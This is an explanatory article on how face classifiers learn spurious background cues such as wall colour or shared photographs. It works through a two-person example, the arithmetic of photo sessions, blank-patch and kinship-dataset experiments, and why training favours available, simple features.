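# Spurious background features in face classifiers: how they are learned and how explanations expose them

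## What a spurious background cue is

A spurious background cue is a property of the surroundings in a photograph, such as wall colour, that predicts the right label in the pictures a model learns from but not in those it classifies later. Such cues are a known source of error in face classifiers, which are models that label photographs of faces. The label may be an identity, an age group, a gender, or kinship (whether two faces belong to one family). Companies sell face classifiers for everyday uses. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, a trade-press analysis of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers up to 61 algorithms for age estimation alone and lists teenagers' social media accounts and supermarket alcohol sales among the uses.

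Developers train a face classifier by giving it labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. To estimate how it will do on new pictures, they keep back part of the collection, called the held-out set, and count how many of those pictures it gets right. They usually split the collection at random, so the held-out pictures were taken in the same rooms, with the same lighting and cameras, as the training pictures.

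### Anna and Ben

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell two colleagues apart and has ten photographs of Anna, all in front of a blue wall, and ten of Ben, all in front of a beige one. The developer trains the model on eight photographs of each person and holds back the other four for testing. The model labels all sixteen training photographs and all four held-out ones correctly. A model would get this perfect score whether it compared faces or only checked if the top corner of the picture was blue. These photographs can't be used to tell which method the model uses, because Anna always appears with the blue wall and Ben with the beige one.

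Well-known face data sets have had the same problem. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, Shamir (2008) cut a small patch without face or hair out of every picture in several standard data sets and trained a simple classifier to name the person from the patch alone. He used 80 percent of each person's pictures for training and the rest for testing, as in the example of Anna and Ben. On JAFFE, which has ten people, patches of blank background gave 94 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ORL, which has forty people and ten pictures of each, a corner of 20 by 20 pixels gave 79 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing, although that corner often included some clothing. The effect was weaker on colour FERET, which has 994 people, but accuracy was still 13.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

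Shamir also proposed a correction, P = C − (B − 1/N), where C is the accuracy on the faces, B is the accuracy on the background alone, N is the number of people, and P is the accuracy that can be attributed to the face. For Anna and Ben, C and B are both 1 and N is 2, so P is 0.5, the same as chance. The formula is harsh, since it would lower the score of a model that really does compare faces by just as much. But nobody could tell from these twenty photographs whether a model was using the faces or the backgrounds.

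### The definition

A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to predict the label. A cue is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the images the model is later used on. The difference between these two sets of images is called distribution shift.

Let *y* be the label and *a* the cue. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) assumes that the joint distribution of *a* and *y* differs between training and test: they are correlated in training but not at test. For Anna and Ben, P(Anna | blue) = 1 in the training set. If both are later photographed equally often in front of every kind of wall, P(Anna | blue) drops to 1/2 and the wall carries no information. If they swap rooms, it drops to 0. The wall then still carries information, but a model trained on the twenty photographs gets every picture wrong. So for a cue to be spurious, the relation between cue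 and label that held in training has to fail.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) defines the background using a mask *m* that is 1 at each foreground pixel and 0 elsewhere. The foreground of image *x* is *x* ⊙ *m*, and the background is *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*), where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In a face photograph, the foreground is the person and the background is everything else, including the wall, the scenery, and the traces of light and camera visible there.

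Anna's blue wall is also a coincidental cue, meaning a spurious cue that matches the label by chance or because of how someone collected the pictures. Not all spurious cues are coincidental. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlations created by sampling from those that exist in the world. Its recurring example of the second kind is that waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do in any representative sample.

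A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, such as "if the wall is blue, the person is Anna". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, including real-world ones.

Researchers also use the term "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not.

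### Why the intended use matters

Nobody can tell from the training photographs alone whether a cue is spurious, because that also depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on. Suppose the developer only wants to sort pictures from two fixed cameras, one at Anna's desk and one at Ben's, and neither of them ever sits anywhere else. The blue wall then predicts Anna as reliably in use as in training, and it is perhaps a better cue than her face, which she sometimes turns away. If the two swap desks, the wall becomes a spurious cue, even though the training set is the same.

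*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017) measured this dependence in real photo albums, with about ten training photographs per person. A classifier given the whole scene, without the person singled out, named the right one of 366 people 27 percent of the time, against 1 percent for chance. A classifier given the head, with hair and a little background, reached 84 percent when the test pictures came from the same stretch of photographs, often near-duplicates shot in a row. Its accuracy fell to 41 percent when the test pictures came from visibly different days or showed a visibly changed appearance. If anything, these figures understate the drop, because the second test involved only 65 people, which made guessing easier. A specialised face recogniser fell only from 68 to 60 percent, so the head classifier is better for labelling photographs from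 one event but worse for finding the same people months later.

Statisticians define a spurious correlation differently, as one that is not causal. By that definition every wall is spurious, since no wall causes a person to be Anna, and the word would no longer separate the walls that cause errors from those that do not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal sense. Of 287 papers, 12 used it, while in 126 the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise, and in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who use the generalisation sense rarely specify which images a cue should generalise to. The complaint is fair, because no cue holds up on all conceivable images, so the definition here includes "the images the model will meet in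 use".

The more serious alternative is to define "spurious" by relevance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is not one the model is meant to use for the task, however stable the correlation is. If the task is to recognise Anna's face, her wall is spurious even in the office with the fixed cameras. The choice of definition depends on whether a developer only wants correct labels or also cares how the model reaches them. The definition by use is helpful because it ties the word to errors that someone can count. The two definitions mostly agree in practice, since anyone who sells the office model as a face recogniser is promising that it will work in other rooms.

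### Four neighbouring notions

**Overfitting** in the classical sense means that a model memorises details of single training images, such as a speck of dust in one photograph of Anna and a crooked collar in another. These details do not recur in the held-out set, so accuracy there drops and the developer sees the problem. The wall does recur in every held-out picture, so a model that relies on it still scores well. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the difference with a network trained on images of stars and moons, in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance accuracy once the positions varied. The possible rules for Anna and Ben compare as follows, assuming that each person appears equally often before each colour in the new rooms.

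| What the rule relies on | 16 training photographs | 4 held-out photographs | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised details of single images | all correct | about half | about half |
| The wall | all correct | all correct | about half |
| The face | all correct | all correct | nearly all |

The two faults can also combine. If two of Anna's training photographs had shown a beige wall, a model could have learned to recognise her by the wall in the other fourteen and memorised those two. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* analyses how memorising such exceptions removes the need to learn the real feature.

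**Confounding by image source** occurs when the source of an image is tied to its label. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) examined a study by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97 percent accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals by their faces. All the "criminal" faces came from one NIST collection of printed police mugshots, digitised with a single camera model and saved as PNG files. The "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections of JPG images, taken of live people with various cameras. An image's source therefore determined both its label and many other properties, any of which could serve as a spurious cue. Bowyer and colleagues argued from the description of the data, so they could not establish which property the network used. Confounding tends to supply many spurious cues at once. With Anna and Ben, the source is the photo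 session. If Anna sat on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, the wall, daylight and camera settings may all differ, and repainting the wall would leave the other differences in place. Chance can also produce a spurious cue, without any such common source.

**Useful context** is background information that still helps to predict the label when the classifier is in use. In an album from one holiday, the beach helps to label a picture in which Anna has her back to the camera. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of the large image collection ImageNet, points out that people rely on context too. The paper uses "spurious" more broadly, for any feature a classifier picks up that is merely correlated with the label, and calls a feature "harmful" only if it triggers the label when the object is absent. It describes a classifier that labelled bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. The equivalent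 test for Anna is a photograph of the empty blue wall. A model with only two labels must give one of them to any picture, so high confidence in "Anna" would be more informative than the label itself.

**Unequal accuracy across demographic groups** is a pattern in the errors that may or may not come from a spurious cue. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that in NIST's tests, leading age-estimation algorithms tend to overestimate the age of East African subjects, while estimates for East Europeans run low or show little bias either way. A gap like this can arise without any background cue, because the training set held few faces from one group. Geirhos and colleagues likewise trace some, but not all, fairness problems to shortcuts. Conversely, a spurious cue need not make accuracy unequal, since the wall rule can be wrong about Anna and Ben equally often.

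### Hard cases

Whether a cue is spurious and whether it lies in the background are separate questions. Hair belongs to the person, so it is never a background cue. Whether it is spurious depends on how long the model must keep working: Anna's fringe is a sound cue for a week but a poor one over five years. Clothing changes faster, though a uniform may stay a sound cue for as long as its wearer keeps the job. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, a classifier that received the whole body fell from 70 percent to 20 percent on different-day pictures. Clothes, hair, make-up and scenery all changed together in those pictures, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

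If Anna wore lipstick at the session but seldom wears it otherwise, it is a coincidental cue like the wall. Because it is on her face, cropping the picture to the face would not remove it. For a gender classifier, by contrast, lipstick correlates with the label outside the data set too. The cue would work tolerably on some populations but fail on women who don't wear lipstick.

Room light is harder to classify because it comes from the background but changes the pixels of the face, as when a blue wall casts a faint blue tint on Anna's cheek. *From Same Photo* (2018) examined this problem in kinship data sets, whose makers had often cropped several faces from one family photograph. Skin colour in such crops also carries information about the colours of the original photograph. The paper trained a network only to detect whether two crops came from the same photograph, and in many cases the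 network scored about as well as published kinship models. By the definitions above, the blue on the wall is a background cue, while the tint on the cheek is a spurious cue outside the background. This distinction matters when reading an attribution map, which scores each region of an image for its part in the model's output, because the map would place the tint on the face, where it could pass for a legitimate facial feature.

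Each camera sensor leaves a faint, fixed noise pattern (photo response non-uniformity) across the whole image, including both face and background, and forensic analysts use it to identify cameras. If one phone took all of Anna's pictures and another took all of Ben's, a classifier could predict the label from the pattern in any patch of the image. Bowyer and colleagues raise this possibility for the mugshots, which Hashemi and Hall had cropped to the face to keep out background effects. A similar trace may also explain a surprising result from Shamir. All ten people in the Yale B collection apparently sat before the same background, yet a classifier identified them from a patch of it with 99 percent accuracy. The experiment does not establish whether the light, the camera or something else made this possible.

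## How a coincidence gets into a small set of face photographs

Anna's ten photographs all show the blue wall and Ben's ten all show the beige one, although nobody planned it. How unlikely this coincidence is depends on how many separate occasions the photographs come from.

### Photographs and sessions

Suppose the developer took the twenty photographs on twenty different days and tossed a coin each day to choose the wall. That gives 2^20 equally likely sequences of walls, a little over a million. Wall color perfectly separates Anna from Ben in only two of them, the one with blue in all her pictures and beige in all of his, and the reverse. The probability of this is 2/2^20, about 2 in a million.

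Hardly anyone takes photographs like that. A photographer usually takes several pictures of a person in one session, and these share background, light and camera. If Anna and Ben each came for two sessions of five pictures, there would be only four coin flips, and the probability of a perfect match would rise to 2/2^4, or 1 in 8. With one session each, it would be 2/2^2, or 1 in 2.

Properties other than wall colour can also line up with the label, such as whether the blind is up, the lamp is on or the flash is on. If there are 20 such properties, each independent of the others and equally likely to take either of two values, then with two sessions per person the probability that at least one separates Anna from Ben is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93 percent. If the photographs had come from twenty different days, that probability would have been about 1 in 26,000.

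In general, with *s* sessions per person and *k* properties, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 2/4^*s*)^*k*.

| Sessions per person | One given property separates them | At least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | almost certain |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 in 32 | 47% |
| 5 | 1 in 512 | 4% |
| 10 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.004% |

The number of photographs does not appear in the formula. If a developer takes fifty pictures per session instead of five, the total rises to two hundred, but the figure is still 93 percent.

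These assumptions are rough. Even odds are the worst case. A lamp that is on in one session out of ten would separate two people with two sessions each only 1.6 percent of the time. Real properties also tend to change together, since a sunny day changes both the daylight and the camera's exposure, so 20 properties may amount to fewer independent ones.

On the other hand, many properties vary continuously. If average brightness hardly changes within a session, a simple threshold separates the two people whenever both of Anna's sessions are brighter than both of Ben's, or both are darker. That happens by chance 1 time in 3, compared with 1 in 8 for a two-valued property. A cue can also be useful to a model without being perfect, and a two-valued property lines up with the label in at least three of the four sessions 5 times in 8. A computer can also measure many more than 20 properties of a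 photograph. The 93 percent is therefore only a rough figure, but finding no coincidence at all with two sessions per person would be surprising.

### What a random split hides

The developer in the example randomly holds back two of Anna's ten pictures and two of Ben's. Each session has five pictures, so at least three from every session stay in the training set. Any property that stays fixed within a session and separates Anna's pictures from Ben's in the sixteen training photographs must also separate them in the four held-out ones. A rule based on the wall therefore scores 100 percent on the held-out set, whichever pictures are held back.

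The developer could instead train on one session of each person and test on the other. A difference in walls between the two training sessions then doesn't help the model identify the people in the test sessions, and a rule based on it averages 50 percent, which is chance. This is a much better test, but it has only two sessions. Each has an even chance of showing the wall that the rule associates with that person, so one such rule in four still classifies every test picture correctly by luck, however many pictures each session contains.

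A famous but probably apocryphal story about a tank detector follows the same pattern. In the usual telling, army researchers train a neural network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. It labels the held-back photographs perfectly but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken in one kind of weather and all the others in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of the story back to 1992 without finding a primary source, and the versions disagree on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud.

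There is better evidence that held-out pictures can make a model look more accurate than it is when they share something with the training pictures. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, studied systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They kept a model unchanged and removed from its test set the people who also seemed to be in its training data. The share of same-person pairs that the model missed rose 3.6-fold at a setting that allows one false match in 10,000, and 13.9-fold at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The overlap in this study was in people, which is intended for Anna and Ben because the model is supposed to recognize them. In their case, the overlap in sessions makes the test misleading.

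Dai and colleagues also measured how much a count of pictures can overstate the evidence. IJB-C, a standard test set, yields 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but it contains only 3,531 people, and comparisons that share a person are not independent. At a false match rate of one in a million, the 15.6 million comparisons were equivalent to about 2.7 million independent ones.

### Blank patches in real data sets

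By this arithmetic, face collections with few sessions per person should contain cues outside the face. The most direct check is Shamir's experiment, in which he tried to identify people from patches of their photographs that showed no face or hair. His program computed 2,633 numbers for each patch, describing the texture, edges and brightness of the patch and of mathematical transforms of it. It then weighted each number by its Fisher score, which is high when the number differs between people but varies little among pictures of the same person. In effect, the program searched far more than 20 properties for ones that separate the people. It gave each new patch the name of the person whose training patch had the closest weighted numbers.

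The accuracies in the table are averages over 50 random 80/20 splits of each person's pictures.

| Data set | People | Pictures per person | Patch as share of picture | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 10 | 4% | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 22 | 8% | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 11 | 18% | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 11 | 18% | 2.6% | 58% |
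| Essex | 100 | 20 | 11% | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 576 | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 5 | 3% | 0.1% | 13.5% |

These numbers mean different things. The ORL figure partly reflects clothing, which is visible in its patches. The makers of Essex gave each person a different background to test programs that separate a face from its surroundings, so 97 percent is expected. JAFFE and the Indian sets are more troubling because their patches look blank and much alike.

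Colour FERET has by far the most people to tell apart, which may be why it looks like the mildest case. When Shamir restricted it to its first ten people, accuracy rose to about 61 percent, where chance would give 10 percent. Several of those ten people's patches look the same to a human viewer.

The 50 runs make the averages steadier, but they do not address the problem of sessions, because each run split the pictures at random, regardless of session. The experiment therefore could not show that sessions were the cause. Shamir suspected the way the pictures were made and suggested that future collections take each photograph of a person on a different day.

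Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended this to photographs of objects. Their explanation is that if someone photographs all of object 1 and then all of object 2, a program can tell the two apart by differences in the room or camera. A slightly darker room would be enough, and a change in the temperature of the camera's sensor or a different person holding the camera might be too.

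Their results fit this account. NEC Animals is a studio collection of 60 objects with a standard background. From a blank corner of 20 by 20 pixels, the program identified the object correctly 33.7 percent of the time, against 1.7 percent for chance. A corner of 200 by 200 pixels raised this to 45.5 percent. The cue was weaker in PASCAL, which gathers pictures from many sources. Small patches there gave 7.6 percent, against 5.3 percent for chance. The comparison is imperfect because the PASCAL patches came from the middle of the picture and could include some of the object.

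Model and Shamir also checked whether the patches held real information about the objects. They trained the program to tell cars from animals using small patches from one collection, then tested it on patches from another. Within a single collection, it was right 63 to 73 percent of the time. Across collections, its accuracy fell to between 48 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing, so it had learned features of the collection rather than of cars or animals.

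They recommend photographing the classes in random order, so that no class has a session to itself. Anna and Ben would both come to every session and take turns in front of the same wall. Nothing that stays the same throughout a session could then distinguish them, however few sessions there were.

All of these experiments used hand-designed measurements, while most current face classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own. The blank-patch test also works for neural networks, and *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) recommends it as an effective check on a network's data. The test's main limitation is that many photographs have no blank area to cut out, so the paper proposes applying transforms such as a median filter or a Fourier transform to the whole picture instead. These transforms affect visible context differently from the faint traces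 of how the picture was made. Shamir (2025), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, tried this approach on six data sets and found that it could distinguish visible context from those traces.

### Can one subtract the background?

Shamir's correction, P = C − (B − 1/N), is meant to remove the part of a recogniser's accuracy that may come from the background. It reduces the face accuracy C by the amount that the background accuracy B exceeds the chance level, 1/N.

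There is no reason why a background that identifies a person should make the face harder to recognise, so the recogniser may be able to get some pictures right from either one. The subtraction ignores this overlap. It treats every picture that can be identified from the background, beyond those guessed correctly by chance, as one that the recogniser could not have got right from the face.

Suppose a set contains ten people, the background patches give B = 0.6, and a recogniser that looks only at faces is right 90 percent of the time. The formula gives P = 0.9 − (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4, although the face accounts for all of the 0.9. If the two kinds of success are independent, 54 of every 100 pictures can be recognised both from the face alone and from the background alone, and the formula discards most of these.

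It can also be wrong in the other direction. Shamir's patches covered between 3 and 18 percent of the picture, and a recogniser that works on a larger area may find more traces of the session than the patch contains. A second recogniser could ignore faces and reach 90 percent from such traces. C would again be 0.9 and B 0.6, so the formula would give a P of 0.4, the same as for the first recogniser, which used only the face.

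On the data sets where the background is most informative, the formula also gives low scores to even a perfect recogniser. One that named every picture correctly would get P = 0.87 on colour FERET, but only 0.16 on JAFFE and 0.04 on Essex. On Yale B, a recogniser with 80 percent accuracy would get −0.09, although an accuracy cannot be negative.

C and B still give the minimum number of pictures that the recogniser got right and the background classifier got wrong. With C = 0.9 and B = 0.6, that is at least 30 in every 100. Measuring the recogniser's accuracy on just the pictures that the background classifier gets wrong is more informative. That leaves more than 86 percent of the pictures in colour FERET, but only two or three per run in JAFFE, which is too few to conclude much. B is still useful because a high value means that accuracy on that data set is poor evidence of face recognition.

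### Pictures from the news and the web

Larger collections of everyday photographs can also have this problem. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used collection, has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people. In *How far can you get with a modern face recognition test set*, Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox (2009) tested a deliberately simple system on LFW, using basic image features and modest tuning. It matched the best published results of the time, but the same kind of system failed on a synthetic test that varied the view of each face more realistically.

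Simple features may also have picked up regularities in the faces themselves, such as people mostly facing the camera, so the result can't be attributed to the background alone. The experiment shows that a high score on LFW did not require solving the hard part of face recognition, but not how much of the progress reported on LFW came from better use of such regularities.

More recently, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, used LFW to compare specialised face recognisers with general vision models, which learn from all sorts of images. They gave each model the same photographs at three crop sizes and counted how many same-person pairs it matched, at a setting that allows one false match in 10,000. One general model, OpenCLIP, matched 65 percent of the pairs from tight crops and 82 percent from the full pictures. The full pictures add ears,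 hair and shoulders as well as the background, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

These general models weren't trained on LFW's labels, so they can't have learned its coincidences the way a classifier learns Anna's wall. They only measure how similar two pictures are. But if two pictures of a person come from the same event, a shared backdrop makes them more similar, which could raise the score without any training on LFW. Not every model did better with more of the surroundings, however. ArcFace, a specialised face recogniser, fell from 99 percent to 33 percent on the full pictures, which Sony and colleagues attribute to its training on tightly cropped faces.

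### Relatives cut from the same photograph

In the kinship data sets, the way people collected the pictures produced a strong cue that didn't depend on chance. Researchers need pairs of relatives, and they often cut the parent's face and the child's face from one family photograph. For the unrelated pairs, they typically combine a parent with a child from another family, and so from another photograph. As a result, whether two faces come from one photograph is nearly equivalent to whether the two people are related.

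Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016), in *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, showed that a very simple method can exploit this in two popular benchmarks, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II. They computed the average colour of each face picture, ignoring lightness, and measured the distance between the averages of the two pictures in a pair. The smaller the distance, the more likely the pair was to count as kin. The method uses no training or facial features, yet it performed about as well as the best kinship models of the time. They advised against using either data set without a compelling reason that took the nature of the images into account.

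A colour match might be partly a real sign of kinship, because relatives tend to have similar skin tones and average colour mixes skin tone with the lighting and the camera's colour settings. Getting around this requires a detector for shared photographs that was trained without any pictures of families.

*From Same Photo*, a paper from Oxford, trained a neural network to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. Web searches for 125 phrases describing groups of people unlikely to be related, such as "business meeting", supplied the data, and 24,827 group photographs with 145,618 faces were kept. Each positive example was a pair of faces from the same photograph. Each negative example replaced one face in such a pair with a face from a different photograph. On held-out pairs, the network's AUC was 98.09 percent. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random same-photo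 pair above a random different-photo pair, so chance is 50 percent.

The team then ran this network on five kinship data sets and treated a prediction of "same photograph" as a prediction of "related". They did not retrain it, but they used the kinship labels to choose the cut-off score and, for each data set, how tightly to crop the faces. The table shows accuracies in percent, and the team took the figures for published models from earlier papers.

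| Data set | Same-photo network | Published kinship models, average | Published kinship models, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.3 | 96.9 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.2 | 94.4 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 67.2 | 74.9 |

On KinFaceW-II, a network trained only on strangers did better than the average kinship model and better than people, who scored 74 percent. A score of 90 percent on KinFaceW-II is not evidence that a model can recognise family resemblance, because a model can reach that score without this ability. Families in the Wild, the largest of the five datasets, has the same weakness to a much smaller degree.

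The numbers may overstate the role of shared photographs. People in the same school or team picture are probably more alike in age and ancestry than people from two unrelated pictures, so the network could have learned to use those similarities too. Shared ancestry would then help it on real relatives, even when their faces came from different photographs. *From Same Photo* describes the network as blind to many such signals, which is partly fair, but the training data do not rule out that it learned them.

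The Oxford team thought it likely that deep networks built for kinship mainly detect shared photographs. That is plausible for KinFaceW-II, where the cue is strong and easy to learn. But two models can be right about the same pairs for different reasons, so similar accuracy does not show that the earlier kinship models relied on this cue.

The claim is harder to support for Families in the Wild, where the average published model scored 17 points above chance but the same-photo network scored only about 9. Unless the kinship models were much better at detecting shared photographs than a network trained to do exactly that, they must have used another cue too. That cue may not be family resemblance, since age, gender and ancestry can also reveal which pairs are unrelated.

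*Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) still listed both KinFaceW sets among the field's public resources, with best accuracies of 96.9 and 97.1 percent, compared with 78 percent for Families in the Wild. The gap is about what one would expect if shared photographs made the KinFaceW sets easier, but it is weak evidence on its own because Families in the Wild also covers more kinds of relatives, including siblings.

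A direct test would run the earlier models on two kinds of pair that the benchmarks mostly lack, strangers from the same photograph and relatives from different photographs. A model that relies on signs that two faces came from the same photograph would classify the strangers as related and the relatives as unrelated. The Oxford team had hundreds of thousands of pairs of the first kind, but used them to train and test its own network and did not run the published kinship models on them.

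## Why training favours the background over the face

Training usually favours the wall over the face, even though both distinguish Anna's photographs from Ben's equally well. A model with only two weights is enough to show why.

### A model with two weights

Let two numbers stand for each photograph. The face feature is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and the background feature is +3 for the blue wall and −3 for the beige one. The background number is larger because a wall fills much of the picture and hardly varies from shot to shot, while a face changes with pose and expression. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

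score = *u* × face + *v* × background

A positive score means "Anna" and a negative one means "Ben". The margin *m* of a photograph is its score if it shows Anna and the negative of its score if it shows Ben, so a positive margin means a correct answer. All sixteen training photographs have the same margin, *u* + 3*v*.

Training starts with both weights at zero and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a loss most quickly. The usual loss for this task is log(1 + e^−*m*). From its slope, each step adds

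η × 1/(1 + e^*m*) × (1, 3)

to the weights (*u*, *v*), where η sets the step size. The middle factor shrinks as the margin grows, so the steps get shorter, but their direction never changes. With η = 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.05, 0.15) and the second to about (0.088, 0.263).

The wall's weight stays three times the face's no matter how long training continues. The wall feature is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. When the margin reaches 1, the weights are 0.1 for the face and 0.3 for the wall, and the face contributes 0.1 of the score and the wall 0.9. The classifier therefore predicts the class indicated by the wall whenever the face indicates a different one.

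These are also the smallest weights that give every image a margin of 1, with size measured as *u*² + *v*². Using the face alone takes weights of (1, 0), with size 1, and using the wall alone takes (0, 1/3), with size 0.11. The mixture (0.1, 0.3) has size 0.1, the smallest possible. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent tends in the long run towards the proportions of the smallest weights that give this margin, whatever the starting point.

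The result depends entirely on the background's strength of 3. A background of strength *B* supplies *B*²/(1 + *B*²) of the score, which is half for *B* = 1 and 99 percent for *B* = 10. A developer who had the two features separately could rescale them to equal strength and so reduce the background's share to half, but a network receives only pixels. Consider a picture of ten pixels, one showing the face and nine showing the wall, each with the value +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. Training from zero gives all ten pixels the same weight, so the wall again supplies nine tenths of the score. In this simple case, a background that covers nine times the area of the face has the same effect as one with a strength of 3.

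### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies what makes a cue strong in real networks. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the image. Anna's face and her wall have the same predictivity and differ only in availability.

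They first built artificial data sets in which two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, each indicated the label with a chosen reliability. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant, like the 3 above, and mixed both features into 100 input values. They then trained a network and tested it on 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features disagreed. They measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did, and called this excess the shortcut bias.

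When both features predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the available feature, and linear models had almost none. This seems to contradict the two-weight model, which is linear but takes 90 percent of its score from the wall.

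The difference comes from whether the cues are noisy. When both cues are sometimes wrong, one balance between them minimises the loss. A linear model can reach that balance whatever the scale of the features, because a feature three times as large needs a weight one third the size. Anna's face and wall are never wrong in training, so many balances fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Small face collections are closer to Anna's case, because perfect coincidences are common in them.

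Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, in which the circle's colour was the shortcut. The shortcut bias of ResNet-18, a standard image network, grew with the size of the circle. Once the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive cue.

They then turned to Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes. The bird always matched the label in 99 percent of training images, while the match of the background varied. As the background became more predictive, the network made many more errors on birds in front of the "wrong" scene, far more than the best classifier would. Several changes to the backgrounds shifted the network's reliance back towards the bird:

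- enlarging the bird, which left less room for the background
- blanking out patches of the background
- removing its colour
- blurring away its fine detail
- adding noise to it

For portraits, this suggests that a tight crop leaves a weaker background cue than a full-length shot. Blurring the background would probably barely weaken the cue from a plain wall, because it doesn't change the wall's colour.

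The same method also worked on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Networks trained to predict the label "attractive" gave smiling more weight than its predictivity justified. A smile is part of the face, so this tendency is not specific to backgrounds.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed to see which cue they had relied on. On simple coloured shapes, three kinds of network relied most on colour. On tightly cropped faces from the UTKFace dataset, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single cue dominated.

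These three cues together did not fully account for the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures where the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues inferred that the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. Even a careful list of suspected cues may therefore be incomplete. The experiment does not show whether the unlabelled cue was in the face or in what remained of the background.

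### Simplicity bias

Colour is also an easy cue because a single threshold can separate blue from beige. Telling Anna from Ben by their faces takes a more complicated rule that works despite smiles, turned heads and shadows. Training tends to find the simplest rule that works, which researchers call simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. A cue like wall colour needs one piece. For a complex feature, they used bands of values that alternate between the two labels, so the boundary needs several pieces.

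In one study, researchers trained networks on 50 features, one simple and 49 complex, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled some of the features among the test examples, which breaks the link between those features and the label. Shuffling all the complex features at once did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95 percent accuracy.

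The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict the correct label only 95 percent of the time, while the complex features always predicted it. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on the test data. When the simple feature was absent, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100 percent.

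It is less certain how far this carries over to photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what a "feature" is in a natural image. They gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The bias was also less extreme in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, where some networks picked up scale and shape as well as colour. A network trained on Anna and Ben may therefore learn something about their faces, as the two-weight model does, without learning enough to recognise them elsewhere.

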